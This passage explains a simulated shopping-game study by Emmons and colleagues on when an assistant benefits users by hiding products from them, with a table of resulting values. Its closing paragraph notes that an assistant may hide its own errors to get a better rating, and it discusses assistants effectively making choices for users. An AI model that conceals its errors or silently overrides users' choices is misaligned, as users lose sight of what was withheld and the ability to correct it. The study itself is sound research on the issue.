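Careless choices create a further incentive, which Emmons and colleagues explored with a simulated shopping game. Each of five products has two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees one quality of every product and chooses by that alone. The assistant sees the other quality for two of the products and can hide any product from the person. Under these rules, the average value of the chosen product is:

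| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person always picks the best they can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

For someone who chooses at random, the assistant should hide four products and in effect make the choice itself. For a careful person it should hide only one, because hiding more makes less use of what the person knows. An assistant that treats a careful person as careless would reduce the average from a possible 1.35 to 1.21, and the person could not see what they had missed.

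An assistant that filters information to be helpful can look the same as one that hides its own errors to get a better rating. A rule against hiding anything would prevent both kinds of behaviour. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could instead show when they have withheld something and let users override the decision.
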